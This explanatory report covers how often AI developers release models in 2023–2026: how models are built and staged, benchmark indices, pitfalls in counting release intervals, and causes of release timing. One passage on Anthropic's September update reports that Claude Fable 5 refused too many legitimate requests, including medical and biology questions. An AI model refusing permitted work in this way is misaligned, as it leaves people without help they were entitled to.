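# The pace of AI model releases: forecasting the next one, and what the pace does to beliefs about AI progress

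## How AI models are built and released, and who releases them

A large language model is a program that learns patterns from vast amounts of text and other data and uses them to write, code, answer questions or operate a computer. Companies such as OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, sell access to these models and replace them often. OpenAI took 34 months to go from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but only six weeks to go from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 in the spring of 2026. People who follow the field now expect a successor soon after any new model, and they may be inclined to judge how fast AI is improving by how often new models come out.

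Whether the pace of releases is a good gauge of AI progress depends partly on which releases one counts. A model's release is the day people outside the developer can first use it. A developer's flagship is the model it presents as its most capable at the time. The frontier is the highest capability that any publicly released model has reached by a given date. Many releases are not flagships, and even a new flagship may not raise the frontier, as is the case for many of them.

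### From the training run to the public

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, divides AI development into six overlapping stages: collecting data, pre-training, post-training, building the product around the model, deployment, and later updates.

Pre-training is the longest stage, taking weeks or months. The developer runs billions or trillions of examples through the model on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which has learned a great deal but makes a poor assistant. The University of New Mexico's *How language models are trained* (2026) shows this by giving two versions of one small model a message from someone who feels overwhelmed with work and asks what to do. The base version continues the text, because nothing in its training marked the message as one side of a conversation.

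Post-training makes the base model useful to people. Developers train it further on examples of good answers and with reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs and penalises bad ones. Reinforcement learning on problems whose answers can be checked automatically, as in mathematics and programming, can also produce a reasoning model, which writes out long intermediate steps before it answers. Developers alternate between training and testing until they are satisfied with the results, then add a chat window, filters and web search to turn the model into a product.

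A finished model still has to pass the developer's own review. At OpenAI, an internal safety group reads one report on the model's capabilities and another on its safeguards, then advises the leadership on whether to deploy it, according to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. The review can change the terms of a release. In September 2026 OpenAI concluded that a model called Astra could, with the right tools and access, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. *Path to Astra* describes it as the first model to reach the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity, which meant stronger safeguards before release. Two months later OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organisations had begun assessing its models and its monitoring.

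Companies often release a model in steps, a practice known as staged release. GPT-5.5 is a typical case. Goldman (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 amid a shift to rapid-fire AI updates*, reports that the Bank of New York had been testing the model for weeks before paying subscribers got it on 23 April 2026. OpenAI held back the programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software use the model, for more safety work. The release date therefore depends on whether a count starts from restricted access, subscriber access or API access. Any of the three is defensible if the person counting states which one they use and applies it to every model.

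### Several releases from one base model

Most leading developers do not publish their training schedules, but the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, does. Its figures show why successors can come so quickly. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports about 56 days between the start of training and the evaluation of the institute's 32-billion-parameter reasoning model (parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model). The base model took about 47 of those days and post-training about nine. The institute used the same base design to make a reasoning version, a version that gives short direct answers, and a smaller version for research on reinforcement learning.

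After releasing Olmo 3, the team continued its best reinforcement learning run for another 21 days and released the result as Olmo 3.1 Think. The extra run used 224 chips, which by the paper's figures comes to roughly 4,700 chip-days, or about 11% of the roughly 43,000 used for the base model. Counting only time, a team could fit five nine-day rounds of post-training into the 47 days it takes to train one new base model. It could also do both at once, using a fraction of its chips to refine the old base model while the rest train the next one.

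The 47 days don't include the research behind the training recipe, which the team first worked out on smaller models, so a new base model takes longer than that to produce. Olmo 3 is also small compared with a commercial flagship model.

In a larger example, the Chinese company DeepSeek released three models from one base model within about three months. It pre-trained DeepSeek-V3 in under two months, using 2.664 million chip-hours. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts post-training at 5,000 chip-hours, less than 0.2% of the total, but that understates the effort because DeepSeek also used the outputs of a separate reasoning model. V3 came out in December 2024 and the reasoning model R1 in January 2025, with the same 671 billion parameters, as the survey *LLMs4All* (2025) records. A revised V3 followed in March, which *Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models* (2025)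 lists with the same size and training figures.

A successor made cheaply through post-training can still be much better than the model it replaces. In Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, Nathan Lambert, who worked on Olmo 3, compares post-training to a Formula 1 season. Teams arrive with a new chassis and engine, then spend the year improving the aerodynamics, and the best teams gain more during the season than from one chassis to the next. Lambert's team raised an earlier model's average test score from 35 to 48 while leaving most of the pre-training unchanged. He also quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as saying that most of the improvement in two successive Claude models came from post-training.

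Lambert thinks post-training mostly draws out abilities the base model already has. Critics reply that it can teach new skills, and he agrees but considers this much less efficient. If he is right, quick successors built on the same base model should bring smaller and smaller gains until a new base model arrives. This is an inference from his theory, and he did not measure it.

### Benchmarks and the Epoch Capabilities Index

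People mostly use benchmarks to measure how much better a new model is. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as a few hundred science questions or a collection of software bugs to repair, and the result is usually a percentage. Once the leading models all score near 100% on a benchmark, it can no longer distinguish them. A new benchmark that every model fails can't distinguish them either. Test questions also leak into training data, and many benchmarks cover a narrow range of tasks, which is why the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that benchmark results are a poor guide to performance in real use.

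Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, tries to get round the first problem by combining many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The method comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Each model gets a capability C, and each benchmark gets a difficulty D and a slope α. A statistical fit then finds the values that best reproduce all the known scores at once, using the formula

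expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Because many models have been tested on overlapping sets of benchmarks, the fit can place two models on the same scale even if they have no benchmark in common. According to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, the fit currently uses 59 benchmarks and 264 models.

A benchmark's slope (α) affects how large an improvement looks. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. On the steeper one, ARC-AGI (α = 0.21), a model with an ECI of 140 should score 25% and a model at 150 should score 72%. On WeirdML (α = 0.08), the same two models should score 39% and 59%. The same improvement is therefore 47 percentage points on ARC-AGI and 20 on WeirdML, which gives developers some room to make a step look bigger or smaller by choosing which results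 to announce.

The scale is arbitrary. Adding the same amount to every capability and every difficulty would leave all the predictions unchanged, so Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. A score therefore has meaning only in relation to other scores, and a gain of ten points is half the distance between those two models. Scores also shift a little when new results are added to the fit, even for old models, and every score except the two anchors has a 90% interval. When the intervals of two models overlap heavily, their order is uncertain.

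A single score also doesn't show which kinds of task a model does well or badly. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better on a coding benchmark, and worse on one that uses images, than their overall capability predicted. Google's Gemini models showed the reverse. Developers can tune a model to do well on popular tests, and Epoch AI sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, do this more aggressively. If so, the index makes the gap between open-weight and proprietary models look smaller than it is.

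### Version names

Developers have no common rule for naming their models. By loose convention, a whole number marks a new generation and a decimal marks a point release within it, as with 5.4 and 5.5.

Model names don't reliably show how much has changed technically. OpenAI trained a new base from scratch for GPT-5.5, which it had not done since GPT-4.5, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5*. That is a bigger technical change than the one behind some whole-number steps, though the name suggests a minor revision. DeepSeek gave V3 and R1 unrelated names although they share a base. Anthropic released two different models called Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in June and October 2024. On the original scale of Ho and colleagues, where the first GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65, the June version scores 1.81 and the October version 1.97. That difference of 0.16 is about as large as the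 step from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, which was given a new name. Users began calling the October model "3.6", and Amodei has used the number too.

A model can also change after its launch. In its technical document for GPT-5.5, OpenAI notes that the comparison figures for older models come from the latest versions of those models. Anyone measuring progress should therefore record each version's date as well as its name.

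### Who releases models

Five of the nine companies that matter most here are American. OpenAI, which makes the GPT models, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, are based in San Francisco. Google (Gemini) and Meta (Llama) are based elsewhere in California, though Google runs much of its AI research from London. Elon Musk's xAI (Grok) started in the San Francisco Bay Area. Three of the companies are Chinese. DeepSeek and Alibaba (Qwen) are in Hangzhou, and Moonshot AI (Kimi) is in Beijing. The ninth, Mistral, is in Paris.

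DeepSeek and Moonshot release the weights of their main models, and Alibaba and Mistral do so for many of theirs. This gives outsiders a firm release date and a file to inspect. With a closed model, they mostly have to rely on the developer to tell them whether the base model is new.

All nine are private companies in the sense that investors or shareholders own them, even if governments help them. A national programme is a model-building effort that a state funds or directs. Switzerland's two federal institutes of technology built one such model, Apertus, with the national supercomputing centre. A hedge fund founded and financed DeepSeek, so it is not a national programme, although commentators often treat its releases as moves by China. The distinction is less clear when a state buys shares in a developer or supplies it with chips, so it helps to ask who pays and who decides on the release.

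### From 34 months to six weeks

OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020 and released GPT-4, the next generation, 34 months later, in March 2023. It released intermediate models in between, including the one behind the first ChatGPT in November 2022.

ChatGPT's success drew in competitors. In September 2024, *The furious pace of AI model releases underscores AI's rapid progress* (Lazzaro, 2024) listed new models from Google, Meta, OpenAI and the Allen Institute, released within several days of each other. Lazzaro wrote that such weeks had once made news but had become almost routine, and that many of the new models were incremental. Technology chiefs told her they found it hard to choose a model because they feared being locked out of later ones.

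That same month OpenAI released a preview of o1, its first reasoning model. Until then, developers had improved models mainly through larger pre-training runs. With reasoning models, they could also use more reinforcement learning or more computing time per answer, neither of which requires a new base model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that capability gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from these two methods.

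By 2026, new models were arriving within weeks of their predecessors. Goldman reports that at the launch of GPT-5.5, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, acknowledged that with so many releases it was "probably getting hard to distinguish one from another". But comparing a six-week gap with a 34-month one overstates the acceleration, because it compares a point release with a new generation. GPT-5 came 29 months after GPT-4, a gap only five months shorter than the previous generation's.

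### What to ask about a new model

When a new model appears, the first thing to establish is who can use it and since when, because the interval since the last release depends on this. The next is which earlier model to compare it with, which could be the developer's previous version, its previous generation, or the best model anyone had released by that date. It also helps to know whether the model has a new base or is an old one with more post-training, and whether the developer released it because training and testing had finished or because a competitor had just done something. If the developer is in another country, the release may be evidence about that country's government or only about one company. Two further questions are whether the release came sooner than past intervals suggested and whether the improvement is larger than the uncertainty in the scores. A model that arrives on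 schedule with a gain of the usual size gives little reason to change one's mind about the speed of AI progress, however much publicity it gets.

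## Counting releases and measuring the time between them

Published counts for 2026 put the time between OpenAI's releases at from under 5 days to 73 days. Most of these counts are sound. They differ because they include different models and date those models differently.

Counting releases takes five steps: choose the developers, decide which of their models qualify, set a rule for dating them, list the intervals between releases, and summarise those intervals. Most disagreements start in the first three steps, though the arithmetic is also easy to get wrong.

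### From dates to intervals

Epoch AI publishes the release dates of models that set new records on its Epoch Capabilities Index. The first four reasoning models on the list are OpenAI's o1-mini (12 September 2024) and o1 (17 December), Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (31 March 2025) and OpenAI's o3 (16 April). The intervals between them are 96, 104 and 16 days, with a mean of 72 and a median, or middle value, of 96. Without the Google model, the intervals are 96 and 120 days, with a mean of 108. Including Google therefore cuts the mean by a third, even though OpenAI's own pace is the same.

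The mean interval between releases is the time from the first release to the last, divided by the number of intervals. The dates in between cancel out, so the mean can't show whether releases came evenly or in bursts. A count should therefore also include the median, shortest and longest intervals.

People often miscalculate the average time between releases by dividing by the number of releases instead of the number of intervals between them. *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (Shao, 2026) describes a run of releases in Flash, Google's line of small, fast and cheap models. The last launch was on 2 September, and counting back 106 days gives 19 May, so the period appears to run from the first launch to the fourth. Four launches have three intervals between them, so the average is about 35 days, not the 26.5 days found by dividing by four. Dividing by the number of releases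 is reasonable only when the period's start and end don't depend on the releases, as with a calendar year.

Small samples are another problem. ARK Invest, an American fund manager, puts OpenAI's median interval between releases at 170.5 days in 2023 and 49 in early 2026. The half day means the 2023 median comes from an even number of intervals, possibly as few as two, since it covers one developer in one year. With so few, moving one release by a few weeks could change the median noticeably.

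### Which models qualify

Some trackers list nearly every release, however minor. LM Market Cap's *Model Release Velocity* (2026) gives each variant its own entry and lists 59 models for September 2026 alone. Evertune's *AI Model Release Tracker* (2026) has 123 entries, including one for a new "save" button in Google's search summaries.

Other counts try to include only important models, but they define importance differently. *The Release Clock* (Segreto, 2026) counts 67 flagship text and reasoning models from seven developers between March 2023 and July 2026. It leaves out image and video models and treats a family of models launched on the same day as one release. *Plotting AI model release cadence* (SwiftAlerts, 2026) leaves out point releases to avoid rewarding developers for inflating version numbers, yet it includes GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. *Visual reference for frontier large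 language models* relies mainly on how developers describe and market a model. That rule is easy to apply, but it makes the count depend on developers' marketing.

The number of releases in a period can depend heavily on the counting rule. Artificial Analysis's *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) covers 8 to 16 July 2026, when xAI, OpenAI, Meta and Moonshot all released models. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 came in three sizes, called Sol, Terra and Luna, so there were six releases if each size is counted separately and four if each launch is counted once. There were none if only models that took first place on Artificial Analysis's index, which combines several benchmarks, are counted, because Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 stayed on top throughout.

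Releasing small variants can make a developer seem to be advancing quickly even when its best model isn't improving. Google released four Flash models in 106 days, but in that time it did not release its flagship, Gemini 3.5 Pro, which its chief executive had promised for June. Shao cites reporting that Flash models take less computing power to modify, so several teams can test changes in parallel. A company can raise its release count with much less computing power than it needs to improve its flagship. The newest Flash model ranked tenth on the Artificial Analysis index, and no Google model ranked higher.

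### Which date to use

Like GPT-5.5, many models have more than one plausible release date. Epoch AI records two for xAI's Grok-3 mini: 19 February 2025, when xAI published the model, and 9 April, when xAI released the version that Epoch AI tested. The two dates are 49 days apart, which is as long as ARK's median interval between OpenAI releases in early 2026.

Previews cause most of the difficulty in counting releases. After the March version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google released another in May and then an upgraded preview, which it said would become the stable, generally available version a couple of weeks later. This sequence could count as one release or four. Counting only generally available models can miss important ones, including the highest-scoring model. Google launched Gemini 3.1 Pro as a preview while its predecessor, Gemini 3 Pro, was still in preview, and according to *Gemini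 Takes the Lead*, the new model went straight to the top of the Artificial Analysis index.

A better rule is to date every model from its first use outside the developer and to mark previews and restricted access separately. The marketing agency Digital Applied follows a similar rule, counting models that the public can download, reach through an API or use in a chat product, and excluding research previews that outsiders can't run.

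Even this rule leaves hard cases. Claude Fable 5 took first place on the Artificial Analysis index on 9 June 2026, but the US government then restricted it. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* reports that Anthropic restored access worldwide on 1 July. Anthropic released Opus 4.8 on 28 May and Opus 5 on 24 July. The intervals between the three releases are 12 and 45 days if Fable 5 is dated to June, and 34 and 23 days if it is dated to July. The mean is 28.5 days either way, but the June date makes the releases look like a burst followed by a pause, while the July date makes the pace look fairly steady.

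### Errors in the data

Trackers also contain plain mistakes. In an April 2026 audit, DemandSphere (2026) corrected six release dates in its tracker of frontier models, which then held about 40 models. In September it checked all 18 of its OpenAI entries against OpenAI's documentation and found nine wrong. Mistakes can also spread from one tracker to another, as DemandSphere found when it traced two earlier pricing errors to another directory.

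Simple arithmetic reveals some errors. LM Market Cap gives an average of about 11.2 models a month over the past 12 months, but its own figures for those months add up to 310, or about 26 a month. *Frontier Model Release Velocity Index 2026 Q2 Report* (Digital Applied, 2026) gives 12 or more substantive releases in the first quarter of 2026 and a pace of about three a week, but 12 releases in 13 weeks is about one a week. The higher figure may describe only the busiest weeks, but *The Model Release Treadmill* (Wondrasek, 2026) repeats both figures as if they were equivalent.

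### One company, six answers

A September 2026 article by the Chinese technology outlet Xinzhiyuan (新智元), *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了* (roughly, "A new flagship every six days"), counts six flagships from OpenAI and eight from Anthropic in the 265 days to 22 September. The table compares its OpenAI figure with five others. Where a source gives only a number of releases, the interval is the length of the period divided by that number.

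| Count | What it includes | Period | Days per OpenAI release |
|---|---|---|---|
| LM Market Cap | Every listed variant | 90 days to November 2026 | 4.5 |
| Wondrasek | GPT-5 variants | 5 February to 5 May 2026 | 18 |
| Segreto | Flagships, with same-day families counted once | January to mid-July 2026 | 35 |
| Xinzhiyuan | Flagships | 1 January to 22 September 2026 | 44 |
| ARK Invest | Median interval | Early 2026 | 49 |
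| SwiftAlerts | Major models, without most point releases | Four quarters to June 2026 | 73 |

The periods differ, which accounts for some of the spread, but the choice of models accounts for much more.

The choice can also change the trend. Segreto and ARK both show Anthropic speeding up a great deal in 2025. Segreto's average interval fell from 116 days in 2024 to 55, and ARK's median fell from 168 to 75. But in 2026 Segreto's average nearly halved again, to 29 days, while ARK's median barely changed, at 71.5. ARK's median was 126 days in 2023, so by its measure Anthropic slowed down in 2024 before it sped up.

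Xinzhiyuan reports that the average time between Anthropic's models fell from 46 days in the first half of 2026 to 26 in the second. As evidence, it lists the release dates of Opus 4.8 (28 May), Opus 5 (24 July) and Opus 5.5 (22 September). But those releases are 57 and 60 days apart, so the Opus line didn't speed up. The shorter average must come from models with other names.

### Adding developers together

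Suppose five developers each release a model every 60 days. Together they average one release every 12 days. If five more join at the same pace, the average falls to one every six days. The combined rate has doubled, although each developer still releases a model every 60 days.

More generally, if developers release every T₁, T₂, T₃ … days on average, the combined interval T follows from

1/T = 1/T₁ + 1/T₂ + 1/T₃ + …

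Each new developer adds releases and so shortens the combined interval, even if that developer releases models slowly. The combined interval therefore doesn't show how often a typical company releases a model. Multiplying it by the number of developers gives a rough estimate of that, as in this table for 2026.

| Count | Developers | Combined interval (days) | Interval per developer (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
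| Xinzhiyuan, OpenAI and Anthropic | 2 | 19 | 38 |
| Xinzhiyuan, Chinese companies | 10 | 9.5 | 95 |
| Xinzhiyuan, all twelve | 12 | 6.3 | 76 |
| Segreto | 7 | 8 | 56 |

Xinzhiyuan's headline figure of one flagship every six days comes from adding at least 28 Chinese models to the 14 from OpenAI and Anthropic. This makes the field look three times as fast as those two companies alone. The combined interval is shorter because it counts more companies, even though the ten Chinese companies release less often than OpenAI and Anthropic, averaging about 95 days between flagships.

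The Japanese newspaper *Nikkei* avoided this problem by measuring each company's own update cycle before averaging. Across five American and four Chinese companies, it found an average cycle of 44 days since April 2026, a third of the earlier figure, according to Sina's *中美AI模型开发周期缩短至1/3，平均44天* (2026). At that pace, the nine companies together would release a model about every five days.

Segreto recognises the pooling problem, which he calls a composition effect. His combined interval fell from 38 days in 2023 to 29, 14 and then 8 in 2026, and he warns that much of the drop comes from new competitors. He adds that including four more developers would shorten the interval further. But his figures show that the leading developers also sped up. Between 2024 and 2026, the combined interval fell by a factor of 3.6, Anthropic's by a factor of 4 and OpenAI's by about 3. Pooling explains why the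 combined interval is 8 days when these two companies' own intervals are about 30, but it doesn't explain why their own intervals shortened.

Extrapolations need similar care. A chart that spread widely online in September 2026 put the interval between releases by OpenAI and Anthropic combined at 73 days in 2023 and 18 days in 2026. Emad Mostaque, the founder of Stability AI, shared it and predicted one model a day by early 2027. The interval on the chart halved about twice in three years. Getting from 18 days to one would take just over four more halvings, or about six years at the same pace. Including GPT-6 Sol and Luna, which OpenAI released on the same day, would also raise the chart's total from 42 models to 44.

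### Whether the pace was still rising in 2026

Broad catalogues show much less acceleration in 2026 than lists of flagships do. In *Honestly, Who Buys SOTA?*, the investor Tunguz (2026) counted about 20 models a month from major developers in the Artificial Analysis catalogue. He found no upward or downward trend between November 2025 and August 2026.

A tracker of 223 releases from ten developers shows a similar pattern. A personal website, mehmetbaykar.com, hosts the list, and an automated research tool analysed it in Keenable's *From one frontier model every 17 days to one every 4* (2026). The list has 21 releases for 2023, 55 for 2024, 84 for 2025 and 55 for the first seven months of 2026. At that rate, 2026 would have about 94, only 12% more than 2025. OpenAI accounts for 63 of the releases and Mistral for 32, more than Anthropic's 27 or Google's 26, so the list is a poor guide to who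 leads the field.

Segreto, by contrast, counts 24 flagships in all of 2025 and 23 in 2026 by mid-July. If both kinds of count are right, the total number of models has levelled off while more of them qualify as flagships. The counts alone don't show whether developers are updating their best models more often or people are using the word "flagship" more loosely.

### When a series ends or changes its name

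Someone who tracks releases by model name can think a company has stopped releasing models when it has only changed the name. In June 2026 SwiftAlerts gave Meta a current release rate of zero, because it had counted no frontier model from the company since Llama 4 in April 2025. Segreto, whose count runs to 16 July 2026, reports a gap of fifteen months and counting. But Meta had released Muse Spark 1.1 about a week before that date, and Artificial Analysis gave it the same score as GPT-5.6 Luna. Segreto may have judged it too weak to include, but anyone looking only for the next Llama would have missed it.

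A model name can also stay in use while its meaning changes. In July 2026 Sol was the strongest version of GPT-5.6. In September OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, followed 19 days later by a cheaper GPT-6 Sol, so a series of Sol models would switch from flagships to a lower tier. Anthropic placed Claude Fable 5 above Opus 4.8, so the newest Opus was no longer the company's best model. By November Google was selling Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Neon, and neither name shows whether the model continues the Pro line or the Flash line. Developers' names also vary between trackers. Artificial Analysis lists Grok under SpaceXAI, and others list it under xAI.

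It is safer to link models by role, identifying the developer's most capable model at each date, and to note where that is a judgement. A count should also record the unfinished wait since the latest release. Gemini 3.1 Pro was already out in March 2026 and its successor had not appeared by early September, so the wait had lasted at least five months. An average of completed intervals would leave this out, and Google's Pro line would look as fast as ever until the next release.

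### Counting improvements instead of launches

Keenable instead counts only the 27 models that took the outright lead on one benchmark index. The average interval over the latest five leaders fell from 147 days at the end of 2024 to 16 a year later. It then rose to 28 days by July 2026, even as the total number of releases edged up.

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to each developer separately. The paper simulates how benchmarks influence AI companies. To set a realistic frequency for publishing scores from the simulation's private tests, it measures how often real developers improve on their own best results.

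Dave and colleagues used Epoch AI's benchmark archive to track eight developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Mistral and Alibaba) on 24 benchmarks. For each developer and benchmark, they listed the dates when the developer set a new best score and averaged the months between them. Suppose a developer scores 40% in January, 55% in March, 52% in June and 60% in September. It set a new best in January, March and September, but not in June, so the gaps are two and six months and the average is four. They dropped any pairing of developer and benchmark with fewer than two such dates, because it has no gap to measure.

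They also left out four benchmarks. Aider-Polyglot and two versions of ARC-AGI receive so many results for minor variants and resubmissions that their results don't reflect real releases, and LiveBench changes continuously by design. For three older tests, MMLU, GSM8K and BBH, they ended the measurement period when the best score by any developer last rose, because the leading models had nearly reached the maximum score by then.

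This left 20 benchmarks and 93 pairings, which they sorted into seven groups such as coding, mathematics and knowledge. They took each developer's median within a group and then the median across developers. The group medians ranged from 2.5 to 3.3 months, and they used three months for the simulation. As a check, they repeated the analysis with only the five developers that had held the frontier at some point since 2023, leaving out DeepSeek, Mistral and Alibaba. No group's median moved by more than 0.22 months.

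The differences between developers are larger. Anthropic's median was 2.9 months, xAI's 3.0, Google's 3.6 and Meta's 4.8, though Meta had usable results on only nine of the 20 benchmarks. OpenAI had the shortest median, 2.6 months, but a few long gaps raised its mean to 4.4, the fourth shortest of the five.

This method avoids the pooling error and doesn't count variants that improve nothing, although it counts a gain of a tenth of a point the same as a large one. It also depends on which models are tested on which benchmarks, since an untested model adds no date. The 93 pairings are not fully independent, because a single strong release can raise a developer's score on a dozen benchmarks at once. The figures combine all the years from 2023 to 2026, so they can't show whether developers sped up. OpenAI's median of 2.6 months is about 78 days, longer than any of the six intervals in the table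 of OpenAI counts, partly because it includes the slower early years.

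## Why a model comes out when it does

A developer with a nearly finished model still has to choose when to release it. Competitors' launches, customers' budgets, planned share sales and company conferences can bring the date forward, while testing, government requests and halts in training can push it back. Forecasts based on the intervals between past releases need to account for these causes, because an interval that a government request lengthened is a poor guide to how fast the developer works.

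### The week of 1 September 2026

Four of the largest American developers released models within three days. On Tuesday 1 September, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, updates of its two most capable models. On Wednesday, Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 and Google released Gemini 3.8 Flash. Both companies stressed gains in coding and in agent tasks, where a model works through many steps by itself. On Thursday, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. IT之家's *科技巨头密集更新AI模型，“模型疲劳”问题凸显* (2026), a Chinese summary of CNBC reporting, also reports that a university in Abu Dhabi released its own family of open models that Thursday.

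Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told CNBC that all the companies were speeding up and that the recent burst was partly due to everyone being back from their summer holidays. Ahmed Abbasi, a professor at the University of Notre Dame, thought the timing was no coincidence, because developers are competing for users' budgets and want to show that they innovate at least as fast as everyone else. Noah Faro, a technology lead at the start-up Farsight, said a company might learn of a rival's plans through gossip, which travels quickly, or from changes in the available computing power, since the big developers rent it from the same few suppliers. Abbasi and Faro are outsiders, and neither cited a case of a company moving a launch date.

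Anthropic had its own reasons to release an update. Fable 5 was expensive, and Fortune (2026) reported in late August that, two months after release, the model's share of companies' spending on Anthropic had stalled at 11%. Customers also complained that it refused too many legitimate requests. Fable 5.1 addressed both problems. Anthropic said its safeguards would interrupt medical and biology questions 85% less often, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*.

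OpenAI's launch looks more like the end of a delay than a reply to Anthropic. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) notes that rumours had placed Astra's release earlier in the summer. On 7 August OpenAI slowed the release because of the model's hacking abilities, and on 1 September it announced that the safeguards were good enough to go ahead. Altman told Bloomberg that the model had taken longer than hoped because of the safety work, according to a machine transcript in Owen's *OpenAI Is Now Rationing Capability by Tier* (2026). But the safety work set only the earliest possible date, and OpenAI could still have picked that Thursday with its rivals in mind.

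If OpenAI wanted to retake the lead, it succeeded only on some measures. In *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*, Ruberry (2026) reports the company's claim that Astra surpassed Anthropic's best models. But Willison reports that Astra scored 61 on the Artificial Analysis index, the same as OpenAI's previous flagship and five points below Fable 5.1. It also trailed the new Muse Spark.

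### How often launches would coincide by chance

Launches cluster by chance more often than one might expect. If each of the nine companies behind *Nikkei*'s 44-day average had a 1-in-44 chance of launching on any given day, regardless of what the others did, there would be about a 40% chance that at least four of them would launch within the same three days at some point in a year. For four companies named in advance, the chance would be well under 1%.

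The second figure is fairer for the September week because nobody had singled out those four companies beforehand. Real launches are also less evenly spread than in this calculation. Companies avoid weekends and holidays, which puts their launches on fewer days and makes clusters more likely even if no company is watching its rivals. Altman's remark about the summer fits this explanation.

China had similar clusters. In 新智元's count of at least 28 Chinese flagship models, four companies launched in the week before the Spring Festival and four more between 20 and 24 April. If 28 launches fell on random days, the chance of four landing in some five-day stretch would be about 30%. The first cluster also has an obvious cause, which is the upcoming national holiday.

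Release dates that fall close together are therefore weak evidence that one company was responding to another. An internal memo or a rescheduled launch is much stronger evidence, and there is some evidence of this kind for two earlier cases.

Google released Gemini 3 on 18 November 2025. Early in December, Altman sent OpenAI's staff a "code red" memo that put improving ChatGPT ahead of other projects, and OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, 23 days after Gemini 3. The Verge reported that competition had led OpenAI to bring the release forward from later in the month. OpenAI's executives replied that they had been working on the model for months and that the memo was not why it came out that week. Both accounts can be largely true. Planning, training and testing a flagship model from scratch takes longer than 23 days, but a developer can release a nearly finished one sooner by moving people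 onto it and cutting short the last round of improvements.

On 5 February 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, within minutes of each other. TechCrunch reported that both had planned to launch at 10 a.m. Pacific time and that Anthropic went 15 minutes early. If so, Anthropic chose its exact launch time to get ahead of OpenAI. It is less clear whether competition explains the shared day, because 10 a.m. is a common launch hour in California and the companies could have chosen the same morning independently.

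### Budgets, share sales and conferences

Customers' budgets can speed up releases even when the most advanced models aren't improving. On 22 September, Anthropic and OpenAI released cheaper models within hours of each other. Nolan (2026), in *What AI slowdown?*, reports that Claude Opus 5.5 cost about 40% less to run than Opus 5, while OpenAI priced GPT-6 Sol and Luna at half the promotional rate for GPT-5.6. Ara Kharazian, an economist at the payments company Ramp, described a price war in which the companies both cut prices on their most expensive models and release cheaper ones that businesses can move to.

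The run continued with Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 28 September and GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September, a week after GPT-6 Sol. *Last Week in AI #345* (2026) describes the series as a race to sell smarter and cheaper models, with price and safety features as the main selling points. The two companies released five new models in eight days, but Nolan did not consider the three from 22 September a major step up in capability.

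Share sales give companies another reason to show progress. Anthropic filed confidentially for a stock market listing on 1 June 2026 and OpenAI did so on 8 June, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models*. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September, Axios expected the company to publish its prospectus as early as the following week. Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq in November and ended its first day worth more than $1.27 trillion, according to 钛媒体's *从“交卷”到“交差”，大模型撞上“发布膨胀”*.

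The sequence suggests a link, but launches are so frequent that almost any filing would fall close to one. A planned share sale also gives the company a reason to be cautious, because a serious accident could ruin the sale and the company has to reassure regulators as well as investors. Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026) reports that Altman has said safety, not business pressure, must decide how fast OpenAI moves.

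Conferences are easier to check because companies announce the dates well ahead. OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol in the week of DevDay, its annual developer conference, which took place the week after the 22 September launches. According to 新智元, Altman said beforehand that he could not remember OpenAI ever having so much to release at once. A conference mostly affects which of several possible days a company picks, and the company may just as easily delay a finished model for it as rush an unfinished one.

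### The economics of launching first

Economists were studying launch timing long before language models existed. In a 1985 paper on pre-emption, Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole modeled two identical firms that can each adopt a new technology. Adoption gets cheaper the longer a firm waits, but the first firm to adopt earns extra profit until the second follows.

Suppose the ideal time to adopt first is June. If one firm plans on June, the other does better by adopting in May, which gives the first a reason to adopt in April. The dates keep moving earlier until going first is worth no more than following, because the extra cost of adopting so early cancels the extra profit. If being first brings only a small advantage, both firms could instead wait and adopt together later, which would leave both better off.

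Unlike these firms, AI companies launch repeatedly, and there are more than two of them. Fudenberg and Tirole found that with more than two firms, the gains from leading and following need not even out. But the basic pressure is similar, since each extra week of work improves a model while giving a rival the chance to launch first.

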